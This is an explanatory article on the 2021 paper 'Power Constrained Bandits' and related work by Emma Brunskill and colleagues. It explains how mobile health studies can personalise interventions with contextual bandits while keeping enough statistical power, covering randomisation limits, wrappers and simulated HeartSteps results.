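# Power Constrained Bandits: Emma Brunskill and Colleagues on Mobile Health Studies That Personalise and Still Detect an Effect

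## The problem the paper addresses and Brunskill's part in it

HeartSteps is a mobile health app that tries to get people to walk more. At five points in the day it can suggest a walk, fitted to the user's location and calendar. Researchers studying such an app want each participant to walk more during the study, which means sending suggestions when they help and holding back when they don't. They also want to know whether the suggestions work at all, because somebody will have to decide whether to offer the app more widely. Yao, Brunskill and colleagues worked out how one study can pursue both aims in *Power Constrained Bandits* (2021).

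For the first aim, researchers often use a contextual bandit: an algorithm that repeatedly sees a situation, picks an action, observes a reward for that action only, and learns which action suits which situation. In the walking study the situation (the "context") might be the hour, the user's location and recent activity. The actions are to send a suggestion or to withhold it, and the reward is some measure of the walking that follows. Since the algorithm never observes what the user would have done under the other action, it has to try both for a while before it can favour one. The usual score for such an algorithm is its regret, the expected reward lost by comparison with an ideal policy that knows which action is best. (A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation.)

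The micro-randomised trial serves the second aim. It randomises each participant at every moment when it could deliver an intervention. In the simplest version, the app flips a fair coin each time. A statistician then compares the moments with a suggestion to those without one and estimates the treatment effect, which is the difference in expected reward between delivering and withholding the intervention. Because chance alone decides who gets a suggestion and when, factors such as sunny weekends don't bias the estimate. The estimate is still noisy, so a study can reach the wrong conclusion. Type 1 error is the probability that a study reports an effect when there is none. Power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Yao and colleagues aim for the conventional values of 5% type 1 error and 80% power.

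### Why personalisation costs power

Suppose a study makes one decision per day for each of 20 users over 90 days, or 1,800 decisions in all, and a suggestion adds 100 steps on average, whatever the situation. If a fair coin decides whether to send each suggestion, it withholds about 900, and users walk about 90,000 fewer steps than if every suggestion were sent, or 50 fewer per user per day. A bandit that learns this almost at once and then sends a suggestion 99% of the time withholds about 18, so the loss is about one step per user per day.

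The users do better with the bandit, but the statistician now has to compare 1,782 decisions with 18. The uncertainty in a difference between two averages depends mostly on the smaller group, so the standard error is about five times as large as under the fair coin. If the fair coin gave 80% power, the bandit's split gives about 9% (treating the decisions as independent, which is an optimistic assumption). Even sending 90% of the time would reduce power to about 39%.

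Contexts can make this worse. Suppose the bandit learns that suggestions help at midday but not after dinner, and from then on always sends them at midday and never after dinner. Every comparison between sending and withholding a suggestion is then also a comparison between midday and evening, and more data of the same kind will not separate the effect of the suggestion from the effect of the time of day.

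Using a bandit can also give a test designed for ordinary randomised data the wrong Type 1 error, or rate of false alarms. The bandit tends to stop choosing an action after a few bad outcomes, so if the action's average is too low by chance, it stays too low, whereas further data correct an average that is too high.

Researchers in education had the same problem when they used bandits to assign students to versions of a lesson. *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* (2019) warned that dividing students unevenly, which is how a bandit benefits them, probably lowers power. *Adversarial bandits for drawing generalizable conclusions in non-adversarial experiments* states that the standard algorithms collect data with less power and more false positives. In its simulations, based on more than 20 educational experiments, a family of bandits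 that favours the apparent winner less strongly avoided these drawbacks.

In a mobile health study, the same person faces the same decision for months, enthusiasm fades, and yesterday's message may affect today's walking. Designers of bandit algorithms often ignore some of these complications, because simple assumptions let an algorithm learn from little data. Statisticians who have to defend their conclusions about the app want to assume as little as possible. The algorithm and the statistical analysis therefore usually rest on different models of the user. Yao and colleagues say this mismatch makes it hard to determine how personalisation and statistical power affect each other.

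### The five authors and the paper's history

The authors are, in order, Jiayu Yao, Emma Brunskill, Weiwei Pan, Susan Murphy and Finale Doshi-Velez. Brunskill is a computer scientist at Stanford who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from the results of its own decisions. Contextual bandits are the simplest form of reinforcement learning that takes the situation into account. The other four authors were at Harvard. Murphy is a statistician who helped develop the micro-randomised trial, and Yao and Pan worked with Doshi-Velez, a professor of computer science.

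They put a first version online in April 2020. A workshop version, *Power-Constrained Bandits* (Yao, Brunskill and colleagues, 2020), followed at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in a workshop on the theoretical foundations of reinforcement learning. The full paper, 51 pages with its appendices, came out at the Machine Learning for Healthcare Conference on 6–7 August 2021. It has no statement of who did what, so Brunskill's own contribution cannot be identified.

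Her other publications show how long she had been working on the problem. On her homepage, Brunskill describes her goal as AI systems that "learn from few samples to robustly make good decisions", and she wants them to find strategies that support people. When the samples are people, the way a system learns also affects how it treats them.

### Brunskill's other work on the same conflict

The earliest of these papers is *Trading Off Scientific Knowledge and User Learning with Multi-Armed Bandits* (2014), by Yun-En Liu, Travis Mandel, Brunskill and Zoran Popović. It proposed that an educational game for children should teach its players and test teaching methods at the same time. A multi-armed bandit is the version of the problem without contexts, in which one of several options, or "arms", is best on average for everybody.

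Liu (2015) describes such a method in detail in *Building behavioral experimentation engines*, a doctoral thesis that Brunskill and Popović supervised. The game was *Treefrog Treasure*, in which players find fractions on a number line. Five design features, such as tick marks and animated hints, gave 64 versions of the line. The experimenter chooses a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the aim is to maximise $w$ times the total reward minus $(1-w)$ times the summed widths of the 95% confidence intervals around the 64 averages.

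Liu's algorithm, UCB-Explore, builds on a standard one that scores each version by its average so far plus a bonus for having been tried seldom, then picks the version with the highest score. At each step, UCB-Explore checks whether the runner-up would have been the better choice under the experimenter's weighting, and if so it raises or lowers the bonus. In Liu's 1,000 simulations of 10,000 plays each, with success rates estimated from 34,197 real players, UCB-Explore usually got a better combination of reward and precision than its competitors. The stakes were low, though, because the success rates of the 64 versions all lay between 38% and 47%. The algorithm also came without any theoretical guarantee.

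Brunskill also co-wrote *Trading off Rewards and Errors in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues, 2017), which gave the idea a firmer basis. Its introduction explains why experiments should serve the people in them. Participants in health and education studies "rarely care about the underlying research questions"; they came to learn something or to get better. There is also a practical reason, because people who have a bad time in an online study leave and do not come back.

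Liu's objective has an awkward property. Reward keeps adding up while confidence intervals shrink towards zero, so the same $w$ means something different in a short study and a long one. Erraqabi and colleagues rescaled the error to remove this. If option $i$ has mean reward $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ and receives a share $p_i$ of the participants, the quantity to maximise over $K$ options is

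$$w\,\bigl(p_1 m_1 + \dots + p_K m_K\bigr) - (1-w)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{s_1}{\sqrt{p_1}} + \dots + \frac{s_K}{\sqrt{p_K}}\right).$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the estimation error, which grows without limit if the share of any option whose results vary goes to zero. For any $w$ below 1, the best allocation therefore gives some share to every such option.

At each step $t$, their algorithm, ForcingBalance, tries an option that has had fewer than about $\sqrt{t}$ trials, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the current estimates to compute the best share of trials for each option, then picks the option furthest below its share. Erraqabi and colleagues proved that with $n$ participants, the shortfall against the best fixed allocation eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, about as fast as for either goal alone.

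The poster *Trading off Rewards and Errors in Multi-armed Bandit for Interactive Education*, by Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues, reports a test on the 64 number lines. With $w = 0.95$, an algorithm that maximised only reward got 97.1% of the best version's reward, with an estimation error of 11.0. Equal allocation got 91.7%, with an error of 5.9, and ForcingBalance got 94.2%, with an error of 6.7. Compared with equal allocation, ForcingBalance achieved nearly half of the reward-only algorithm's gain in reward with about a sixth of its added error.

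That is a good trade-off, but somebody still has to choose $w$, and it is hard to explain to a funder or an ethics board what 0.95 means. Liu suggested that an experimenter might instead prefer to "maximize reward subject to at least x knowledge", and Erraqabi and colleagues noted that their weighted sum is a mathematical relaxation of such a constraint.

Two later papers instead examine how good a policy for future users one can learn from the study's data. In *Design of Experiments for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, Zanette, Dong and colleagues (2021), with Brunskill as the senior author, dropped adaptation during the study. Their motivating case was a programme that texts literacy tips to families, run by the kind of organisation that can manage a fixed experiment but has no engineers to run a learning algorithm live.

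The method needs a record of past contexts but not of rewards. A planning step goes through these contexts one by one, each time choosing the action whose outcome would be most uncertain given the choices so far, and produces a collection of policies. In the real study, each new participant gets an action from a randomly drawn policy in this collection, and the procedure does not change in response to results. When rewards depend linearly on $d$ features, roughly $d^2/\epsilon^2$ observations are enough to find a policy within about $\epsilon$ of the best one. Up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case. Only later users benefit from what the study learns while it runs.

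Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *Proportional Response*, again with Brunskill among the authors, let the experimenter choose how much current participants should give up for later ones. Their algorithm has a setting $\omega$ that runs from 1 to the number of actions. On favourable problems, where one action is clearly best in every context, raising $\omega$ improves the guarantee for the final policy by a factor of up to $\sqrt{\omega}$ and worsens the guarantee for regret during the study by the same factor. They also proved that any algorithm that achieves this improvement on such problems has to pay about that price. So the conflict is not just a defect of the algorithms people happen to use. (With only two actions, send or withhold, $\omega$ cannot exceed 2, which leaves little to adjust.)

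Brunskill's most recent paper on experiments, *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li, 2026), considers studies in which researchers choose the participants as well as the treatments. Clinicians might, for example, recruit patients with a rare genetic marker. The paper's algorithm computes the most informative mix of patients and treatments and samples from it. This can improve the guarantee on the final policy by a factor of up to $\sqrt{d}$, and the algorithm needed fewer samples than the alternatives in tests on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and on joke recommendations. As with Zanette and colleagues, the guarantee concerns the final policy, and finding a good policy does not test whether the intervention works.

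### What the 2021 paper claimed as new

Yao and colleagues took up the constraint that the earlier papers had only mentioned, and expressed it as statistical power, a measure trial designers already use. The designer sets the power, for example at 80% for an effect of a certain size, and the algorithm may personalise as much as that requirement allows. They promised low regret for each user during the study and guaranteed power to detect an average effect across users afterwards, and wrote that, to their knowledge, "bandit algorithms with power guarantees are novel".

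Clinical trialists had long used designs that shift patients towards the treatment that seems to be working better. Liu, whose thesis reviews several of these designs, calls them often heuristic. "Power Constrained Bandits" added a guarantee for the narrower case of contextual bandits that make many decisions about the same person, with an effect that may change over time. The 2019 article on educational experiments had already identified a gap, noting that Liu and colleagues and Erraqabi and colleagues studied the accuracy of measurements but did not systematically examine how bandits affect statistical tests.

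The guarantee also covers algorithms that other people designed. A research team may already have a bandit that works well in its field but rests on assumptions that statisticians would not accept for the final analysis. The team can keep using it, because Yao and colleagues calculate limits on the probability of sending a suggestion and supply wrappers that keep the algorithm's choices within those limits.

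## How to calculate the limits on randomisation

Designers of a micro-randomised trial usually fix the probability of a suggestion first, then work out how many people they need. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*, derived a formula for that number and applied it to HeartSteps, with a probability of 0.4 at each decision point in a 42-day study. Yao and colleagues instead take the number of users and the study length as given, and solve for how far the probability can move from 50% before power drops below the target.

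### Modelling the effect and the baseline

The calculation starts with a model of the treatment effect. For one user on one day, let $H$ be everything the app has recorded so far, $A$ the action (1 for sending a suggestion, 0 for withholding it), $R$ the reward, and $\pi$ the probability with which the algorithm sends. The designers choose a list of features $Z$ that they can calculate from the history, and assume that the effect is a weighted sum of them:

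$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid A=1, H] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid A=0, H] = Z^{\top}\delta.$$

The test checks whether the unknown weights $\delta$ are all zero. If $Z$ is just the number 1, the effect is the same every day. Adding the day number and its square lets the effect grow and then fade.

Most of the variation in walking has nothing to do with the app. It goes into the marginal reward $\gamma(H)$, which is the expected reward given the history, averaged over whether the app sends a suggestion. The expected reward is then

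$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid A, H] = \gamma(H) + (A - \pi)\,Z^{\top}\delta.$$

(Putting in $A=1$ and $A=0$ and subtracting gives back $Z^{\top}\delta$.) The true $\gamma(H)$ could be very complicated, so the statistician uses a rough "working model", $B^{\top}\gamma$, where $B$ is another list of features, such as a trend over time. The estimates of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are the values that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{users}}\sum_{\text{days}} \frac{\bigl(R - B^{\top}\gamma - (A-\pi)Z^{\top}\delta\bigr)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

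This is an ordinary regression, except that it uses the centred action $A-\pi$ in place of $A$ and divides each squared error by $\pi(1-\pi)$.

### Why a bad working model does not bias the estimate

Suppose the working model predicts 5,000 steps for a Saturday, the true marginal reward is 6,000, and the app sends a suggestion with probability 0.8. The centred action is 0.2 if the app sends one and −0.8 if it doesn't. In the equation that determines $\delta$, the model's error of 1,000 steps therefore contributes +200 with probability 0.8 and −800 with probability 0.2, which averages to zero. The error cancels in this way whatever its size and whatever the probability, because the history fixes the error before the app makes its random choice. A bad working model therefore makes the estimate noisier without pushing it up or down.

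Dividing by $\pi(1-\pi)$ makes every decision count equally. The centred action varies most when $\pi$ is near 50%, so an unweighted regression would give most influence to decisions where the better action was uncertain. The effect on those occasions may be untypical. The weights require a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so this test cannot use data from an algorithm that picks its actions without any randomness.

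Both changes come from *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (2016), by Boruvka, Susan Murphy and colleagues. In one of its simulations, 30 people had 30 decisions each, and the probability of treatment depended on a circumstance that also changed the effect, much as it would under a bandit. The true average effect was −0.2. When the circumstance mattered most, a standard regression without these changes gave an average estimate of −0.10, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. The centred and weighted regression gave an average estimate of −0.20, and its intervals contained the true value 95% of the time.

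Theorem 1 of Yao and colleagues is a small adaptation of this earlier result. As the number of users $N$ grows, the estimate $\hat\delta$ becomes normally distributed around the true $\delta$, with covariance $\Sigma/N$. Here $\Sigma = QWQ$, where $Q$ is the inverse of $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t Z_tZ_t^{\top}]$ and $W$ measures the noise. The theorem requires the effect model to be correct, but the working model can be wrong.

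### From the test to the limits

The test statistic is $N\hat\delta^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\delta$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimate of $\Sigma$. With a single feature, this is the ratio of the estimated effect to its standard error, squared. If there is no effect, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. At a Type 1 error of 5%, the statistician reports an effect when the statistic exceeds 3.84 for one feature or 7.81 for three.

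If there is an effect, the distribution shifts upwards by an amount that depends on $N\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, called the non-centrality parameter. The larger this number, the higher the power. Let $c$ be the value that gives exactly the required power. For 80% power it is 7.85 with one feature and about 10.9 with three, so a more flexible effect model needs more data. (The paper's main text has two misprints here. It inverts $W$ in the formula for $\Sigma$, which the appendix proof gets right, and it defines $c$ by setting the power equal to $\beta_0$, the chance of missing the effect, where it should be $1-\beta_0$.)

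Theorem 2 finds the probabilities that give this value. Suppose that the working model is correct, the noise has constant variance $\sigma^2$, and neither the history nor the action predicts it. If the app uses the same probability $\pi$ throughout, the covariance simplifies to $\Sigma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}\,Q$. Setting the non-centrality parameter equal to $c$ then gives

$$\pi(1-\pi) = \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 c}{N\,\delta^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sum_t Z_tZ_t^{\top}\bigr]\,\delta}.$$

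The denominator is less forbidding than it looks. Since $\delta^{\top}Z_tZ_t^{\top}\delta$ is the square of the effect on day $t$, the denominator is just the expected sum of squared daily effects over all users. The quadratic equation has two roots, which are the randomisation limits:

$$\pi_{\min} = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-4\Delta}}{2}, \qquad \pi_{\max} = \frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\Delta}}{2}.$$

Theorem 3 extends this result from an app that always uses one of the two limits to every policy that stays between them. A decision made with probability $\pi$ adds noise to the estimate in proportion to $1/(\pi(1-\pi))$, which is largest at the limits, so moving any probability inwards never lowers the power. The algorithm can change its probabilities from day to day based on anything in the user's history. The proof covers even a policy that an adversary designs to minimise power, so the same limits work for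 any bandit algorithm.

The theorems also assume that users are independent of one another, an assumption that would fail if, for example, the app let friends compete. Each user has a separate copy of the algorithm, because pooling their data would link their histories. Designers have to specify the size of the effect and of the noise in advance. If the features in $Z$ depend on earlier suggestions, the sum of squared effects depends on the algorithm too, so designers need to plan for the worst case.

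### A worked example

Suppose a suggestion has the same effect every day, equal to 0.16 standard deviations of the noise, and the app makes one decision a day for 90 days. The squared effects add up to $90 \times 0.16^2 = 2.304$ per user. With 20 users, a Type 1 error of 5% and 80% power,

$$\Delta = \frac{7.85}{20 \times 2.304} \approx 0.170,$$

and the limits are about 22% and 78%. Even if the algorithm is sure that a suggestion would help, it has to withhold it 22% of the time.

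With 40 users, $\Delta$ halves and the limits widen to about 9% and 91%. With 14 users, the limits are 42% and 58%, which leaves little room to personalise. With 13 users, $\Delta$ is 0.262 and there is no solution, because $\pi(1-\pi)$ can never exceed 0.25. The study would fall short of 80% power even with a fair coin toss every day.

Users are sometimes unavailable, for instance because they are driving. Liao and colleagues' formula accounts for this by counting only the decisions at which the app could send something, whereas the formula for the limits assumes that it always can. If the 20 users in this example were available on only half the days, $\Delta$ would double to 0.34 and there would again be no solution.

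### The simulated walking study

Yao and colleagues tested their limits on randomisation in a simulator based on HeartSteps, with 20 users and one decision a day for 90 days. They repeated the simulated study 1,000 times to measure its power. The reward is the square root of the day's step count. Without suggestions, the reward falls steadily from 125 to 50 over the study, which is a drop from about 15,600 steps a day to 2,500. The noise has a standard deviation of 30.

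The effect model has three features: a constant, the day, and the day squared. A suggestion adds 6 to the reward at the start, slightly more around day 21, and nothing by day 90. The average is about 4.8, or 0.16 standard deviations, as in the worked example. The reported limits are 0.243 and 0.757. (The printed settings don't quite reproduce them. Put through the formula, they give about 0.285 and 0.715, and the main text places the peak effect on day 45, so the code may have used slightly different values.)

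The tests used three existing bandit algorithms, ACTS, BOSE and linUCB, and moved any probability outside the limits to the nearest limit. Power was 0.789 for ACTS and 0.797 for linUCB, both within simulation error of the 0.80 target. BOSE reached 0.901 because it often randomises at 50%, and always randomising at 50% gives 0.911.

These results were correct even though the simulator breaks the assumption that the history does not predict the noise. Its noise is autocorrelated, with a correlation of about 0.7 between one day and the next, so a user who walked unusually far yesterday will probably do so again today. This seems to do little harm, for much the same reason that centring works. The app makes a fresh random choice each day, so the products of errors from different days average to zero. Liao and colleagues also found that autocorrelation made no difference to power in simulations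 with a fixed probability.

### What happens when the designers guess wrong

The limits are only as accurate as the guesses used to calculate them. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of several kinds of mistake and described the power as "reasonably robust". The table gives the results for the walking study. Each power estimate has a margin of error of about 0.02 to 0.03.

| What the designers got wrong | Limits | ACTS | BOSE | linUCB |
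|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.243 and 0.757 | 0.789 | 0.901 | 0.797 |
| Effect guessed 10% too large | 0.187 and 0.813 | 0.724 | 0.841 | 0.726 |
| Effect guessed 9% too small | 0.335 and 0.665 | 0.862 | 0.918 | 0.879 |
| Noisier weekends treated as average days | 0.433 and 0.567 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.824 |
| Falling baseline treated as constant | 0.243 and 0.757 | 0.792 | 0.885 | 0.818 |
| One feature left out of the effect model | not reported | 0.516 | 0.709 | 0.398 |

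Guessing the effect 10% too large makes the limits too wide and reduces the power of ACTS and linUCB by about seven percentage points. The formula predicts a similar loss in the worked example, from 80% to about 72%. An error of 10% is small for a quantity the study has yet to measure, and larger errors reduce power quickly because the formula squares the effect. Liao and colleagues therefore advise designers to be conservative about the size of the effect, which here means accepting narrower limits and less personalisation.

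Power held up in the weekend test because the app randomised at close to 50:50, with hardly any room to personalise, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. The noise variance was 2.25 times as large at weekends as on weekdays. The designers treated it as constant but used the correct average, and the extra noise tightened the limits given by the formula to 0.433 and 0.567. If they had planned with the weekday variance and kept the original limits, the formula implies power of only about 66% for an algorithm that stays at the limits.

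Mistakes about the baseline seem to matter least. Yao and colleagues prove that a wrong working model lowers power, because whatever it leaves unexplained adds noise, but the proof doesn't show by how much. In the simulator, treating a steeply falling baseline as constant made almost no difference. A better working model can still help. *A Meta-Learning Method for Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects* (2023) compared the regression of Boruvka and colleagues with two newer versions on data from a study of phone prompts. The newer versions detected a small harmful effect on users' mood that the older one missed, and were 1.2 to 1.3 times as efficient at estimating how effects changed over the weeks. In the worked example, a method 1.25 times as efficient would widen the limits from 22% and 78% to about 16% and 84%.

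Leaving a feature out of the effect model is much more serious. When the designers dropped the squared term, power fell to 0.516 for ACTS and 0.398 for linUCB, so a study using linUCB would miss a real effect more often than it found one. These results are hard to call robust, although the paper describes them that way in the table's caption.

The limits are a more likely cause than the regression, because a fair coin still had a power of 0.927 with the same feature missing. In the simulator, the squared term makes the effect fade. If the designers delete it and keep the other two weights, they plan for an effect that keeps growing for 90 days, and the formula gives limits of about 7% and 93%. At those limits the true effect would be detectable only about 36% of the time, which is close to the result for linUCB. This is a reconstruction, because the paper doesn't report the limits it used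 in this test, but it fits the result in another of the paper's simulated environments, where the missing feature had little weight and the power of linUCB barely changed (0.787 against 0.788).

If this is right, the dangerous mistake is to use an effect model that omits whatever makes the effect fade. Designers can guard against this by calculating the limits under several plausible models and using the narrowest limits.

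### False alarms in a small study

The theorems describe what happens as the number of users grows without limit, but the simulated studies had only 20. When Yao and colleagues removed the effect from the simulator, the test still gave a false positive in 6.1% to 7.5% of studies, depending on the algorithm, against a target of 5%. They describe the excess as not significant, but the paper's error margins exclude 5% for three of the six policies. Randomising with a fair coin gave a rate of 7.2%, so adaptive randomisation isn't the cause.

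They explain that the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ tends to be too small when there are few users, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Statisticians have long known this, and the paper names two remedies: adjusting the covariance upwards, or taking the threshold from Hotelling's $T^2$ distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in $\hat\Sigma$. Liao and colleagues had already used both in their sample-size work, and Boruvka and colleagues adjust the covariance whenever a study has 50 people or fewer.

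Either remedy makes it harder to report an effect, so it also lowers power. In the worked example with 20 users, replacing the chi-squared threshold with its small-sample counterpart reduces power at the limits from 80% to about 75%. A study of this size should therefore include the correction when it calculates the limits, which makes them somewhat narrower.

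## How to fit a learning algorithm inside the limits

Once a research team has calculated its randomisation limits, it has to keep the learning algorithm within them. Yao and colleagues describe three ways to do this, which they tested on ACTS, BOSE and linUCB.

### The three algorithms

Greenewald, Tewari, Susan Murphy and colleagues introduced action-centred Thompson sampling (ACTS) in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017). Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of the treatment effect, draws one at random, and sends a suggestion if that value is positive. If the data so far give a 95% chance that a suggestion would help in the present context, the algorithm sends one with probability 0.95. To learn the effect, ACTS multiplies each reward by the centred action $A-\pi$. The baseline cancels out on average, as it does in the statistician's regression,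 leaving $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the treatment effect. ACTS therefore doesn't require a model of how much people walk without a suggestion.

BOSE (bandit orthogonalised semiparametric estimation) also centres the action. Akshay Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis introduced it in *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits* (2018). (The first author of *Proportional Response* is a different Krishnamurthy.) If the evidence rules out one of two actions in the current context, BOSE takes the other. Otherwise it tosses a fair coin. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that an algorithm needs some randomness if the baseline can change arbitrarily. An opponent who can predict the next action can lower the baseline by exactly as much as a good action would add. Every observed reward is then zero and the algorithm learns nothing, so there are cases in which it picks the worse action at least half the time.

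linUCB (linear upper confidence bound) assumes much more about users. It models the whole reward under each action, baseline included, as a weighted sum of known features. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the action with the higher total. It makes no random choices, so without limits the test cannot use its data.

### Probability clipping

In the simulated walking study, the limits are 0.243 and 0.757. If the algorithm would send a suggestion with probability 0.95, probability clipping lowers this to the nearest limit, so the app sends it with probability 0.757. Clipping would leave a probability of 0.6 unchanged. The algorithm learns from what the app did and the reward that followed. The statistician records the same data, plus the probability the app used (0.757 in the first example), which the regression needs.

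Clipping is simple, but it changes the data the algorithm learns from. A proof of low regret may depend on the algorithm's choices being unclipped, so researchers have to check each algorithm separately. The usual comparison is with a clipped oracle, an ideal policy that is given the better action but can take it with a probability of at most 0.757.

ACTS needs no new proof, since Greenewald and colleagues built limits into it from the start. They did so because they worried that an app would overwhelm people if it sent too many messages and lose them if it sent too few, a concern that had little to do with power. They left the choice of limits to researchers who know the field, and measured regret against the best policy under the same limits. With $d$ features and $T$ decisions, this regret grows at most roughly in proportion to $d^2\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards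 zero as $T$ grows. Using recorded HeartSteps data and limits of 0.2 and 0.8, they estimated that ACTS would raise step counts by 3.9% over the study's fixed probability, compared with 1.6% for ordinary Thompson sampling.

For BOSE, Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that one can run the clipped algorithm and the clipped oracle on the same random draws. When both prefer the same action, a draw that forces the other action on the algorithm also forces it on the oracle, so clipping adds nothing to the difference between them. Yao and colleagues give a proof for OFUL, a close relative of linUCB. They had to alter the algorithm slightly so that it ranks actions by expected reward after clipping.

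### Data dropping

Yao and colleagues offer two wrappers for algorithms without such a proof. A wrapper controls what the app does with the algorithm's output and which data the algorithm gets back, without changing the algorithm's code.

The main one is data dropping. If the algorithm's probability is already within the limits, the wrapper does nothing. If it is 0.95, the wrapper draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1:

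- If $u$ is at most 0.757, the app sends a suggestion. The algorithm would have sent one too, so it receives the result.
- If $u$ is between 0.757 and 0.95, the app sends nothing, although the algorithm would have sent a suggestion. The wrapper hides this round from the algorithm.
- If $u$ is above 0.95, the app sends nothing and the algorithm would have done the same, so it receives the result.

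The app sends with probability 0.757, as under clipping, but the algorithm never receives data from the 19.3% of rounds in which the limits changed its action. The statistician still uses data from every round in the analysis.

Theorem 4 shows that the algorithm's regret guarantee still holds, apart from a loss described below, if the contexts do not depend on what happened earlier or if the original guarantee holds even when an opponent chooses the contexts. Otherwise, hidden rounds could undermine the guarantee. For example, one feature in the HeartSteps data is the number of messages the user received in the past week, which depends on rounds the algorithm may never have received. ACTS and BOSE can handle such a feature because they meet the second condition, while OFUL relies on the first.

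The proof relies on the algorithm receiving only data it could have collected by itself. This is exactly true for an algorithm like linUCB, which loses the same share of rounds in every context, but slightly off for one that randomises. In the example, the algorithm receives 80.7% of the rounds, and the app sent a suggestion in 93.8% of those (0.757 out of 0.807), whereas the algorithm on its own would have sent one 95% of the time. It also loses more rounds in contexts where it strongly favours one action. The proof treats the algorithm without randomness as the worst case and does not account for this difference, which is probably small in practice.

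### Action flipping

With action flipping, the algorithm picks an action and the wrapper sometimes reverses it. If the algorithm picks "send", the app sends with probability 0.757. If it picks "withhold", the app still sends with probability 0.243. In the example, the overall probability of a suggestion is

$$0.95 \times 0.757 + 0.05 \times 0.243 \approx 0.731.$$

The algorithm stores its choice with the reward and receives no signal that the app may have done the opposite. The statistician records the action the app actually took and the probability of 0.731.

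The flips are indistinguishable from extra reward noise in the algorithm's data. Theorem 5 requires that the algorithm's original guarantee still hold with this noise. The common linear algorithms satisfy this condition because bounded rewards stay bounded and a mixture of two linear functions is still linear. Some algorithms for adversarial problems don't, because they assume that an opponent fixes the rewards exactly. When the condition holds, the regret against a clipped oracle is no larger than the algorithm's original bound.

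A practical disadvantage of flipping is that it pulls every probability towards 50%, even those already inside the limits. A probability of 0.6 becomes 0.551. Flipping also shrinks the effect the algorithm measures, because the average difference between the rounds where it chose "send" and those where it chose "withhold" is only 0.514 (0.757 minus 0.243) times the real effect. The algorithm would need almost four times as much data to estimate the effect with the same relative precision.

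### What the power guarantee costs the users

Let $R(T)$ be the most regret the original algorithm can have over $T$ decisions. Theorem 4 states that with data dropping, the expected regret is at most

$$R(\pi_{\max}T) + (1-\pi_{\max})\,T.$$

In the worst case, the algorithm always gives one action a probability of 1, and the wrapper overrides that choice in a fraction $1-\pi_{\max}$ of the rounds. In a 90-day study with the limits above, the algorithm acts and learns as usual on about 68 days, which give the first term. On the other 22 days, the app does the opposite of what the algorithm chose, and the second term counts each of those days as a loss of 1, the largest possible in the formula.

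For a good algorithm, $R(T)$ grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$. If a study with the same limits ran four times as long, the first term would double and the second would quadruple. Learning cannot reduce the second term, because the app has to keep taking the apparently worse action so that the study can detect an effect.

The clipped oracle must do this too, so the second term disappears when Yao and colleagues compare an algorithm with it. That is a fair way to judge the learning, but when they write that an algorithm "retains its original regret guarantees", they mean compared with other policies that obey the limits. Compared with an app that does what is best for the user, the loss still grows in proportion to the study's length, because guaranteeing power requires the limits.

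The limits can force the worse action on fewer days if the designers recalculate them for a longer study, because more days provide more evidence. In the earlier example, with 20 users and a constant effect, the limits for 90 days force the worse action on about 20 days per user. For 360 days, the limits would be about 4% and 96%, and would force it on only about 16 days per user. If the effect fades, the extra days add little evidence and the limits hardly widen, though a wrong action then does little harm.

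### Power and reward in the walking study

The table shows the results of the simulated walking study. Reward, in thousands, is the sum of the square roots of a user's daily steps over 90 days, with a margin of error of about 0.01. The rewards for the two oracles come from adding the other policies' reported rewards and regret.

| Policy | Power | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin every day | 0.911 | 8.089 |
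| ACTS, no limits | 0.390 | 8.271 |
| ACTS, clipped | 0.789 | 8.204 |
| BOSE, no limits | 0.667 | 8.109 |
| BOSE, clipped | 0.901 | 8.094 |
| linUCB, no limits | test not usable | 8.295 |
| linUCB, clipped | 0.797 | 8.201 |
| Clipped oracle | not reported | 8.206 |
| Ideal policy without limits | not reported | 8.312 |

Clipping doubled the power of ACTS and kept about 63% of its gain over the fair coin (0.115 out of 0.182). At the simulator's levels of walking, that gain is roughly 250 extra steps a day, compared with about 400 for ACTS without limits. Clipped ACTS was 0.108 short of the ideal policy but within 0.003 of the clipped oracle, so nearly all of the shortfall came from the limits.

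Clipped BOSE gained almost nothing over the fair coin. BOSE gained little without limits either, so clipping doesn't explain the result. BOSE keeps tossing a coin until it has clear evidence, and one user's data rarely provide any. Even after 90 days of fair coin tosses, the standard error of one user's average effect would be about 6.3, while the effect averages about 4.8.

This makes the success of ACTS and linUCB rather surprising, since each user has a separate copy of the algorithm. ACTS without limits achieved 82% of the possible gain over the fair coin, but an algorithm that starts neutral and learns from such noisy data should do considerably worse. The paper doesn't explain this, though tuning may be part of the reason. Yao and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings, such as the spread of ACTS's initial distribution, to maximise the average reward of 1,000 simulated users. They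 acknowledge that a real study could not do this, and say they wanted the versions without limits to perform as well as possible. The rewards in the table are therefore close to a best case, but the power guarantee doesn't depend on the tuning.

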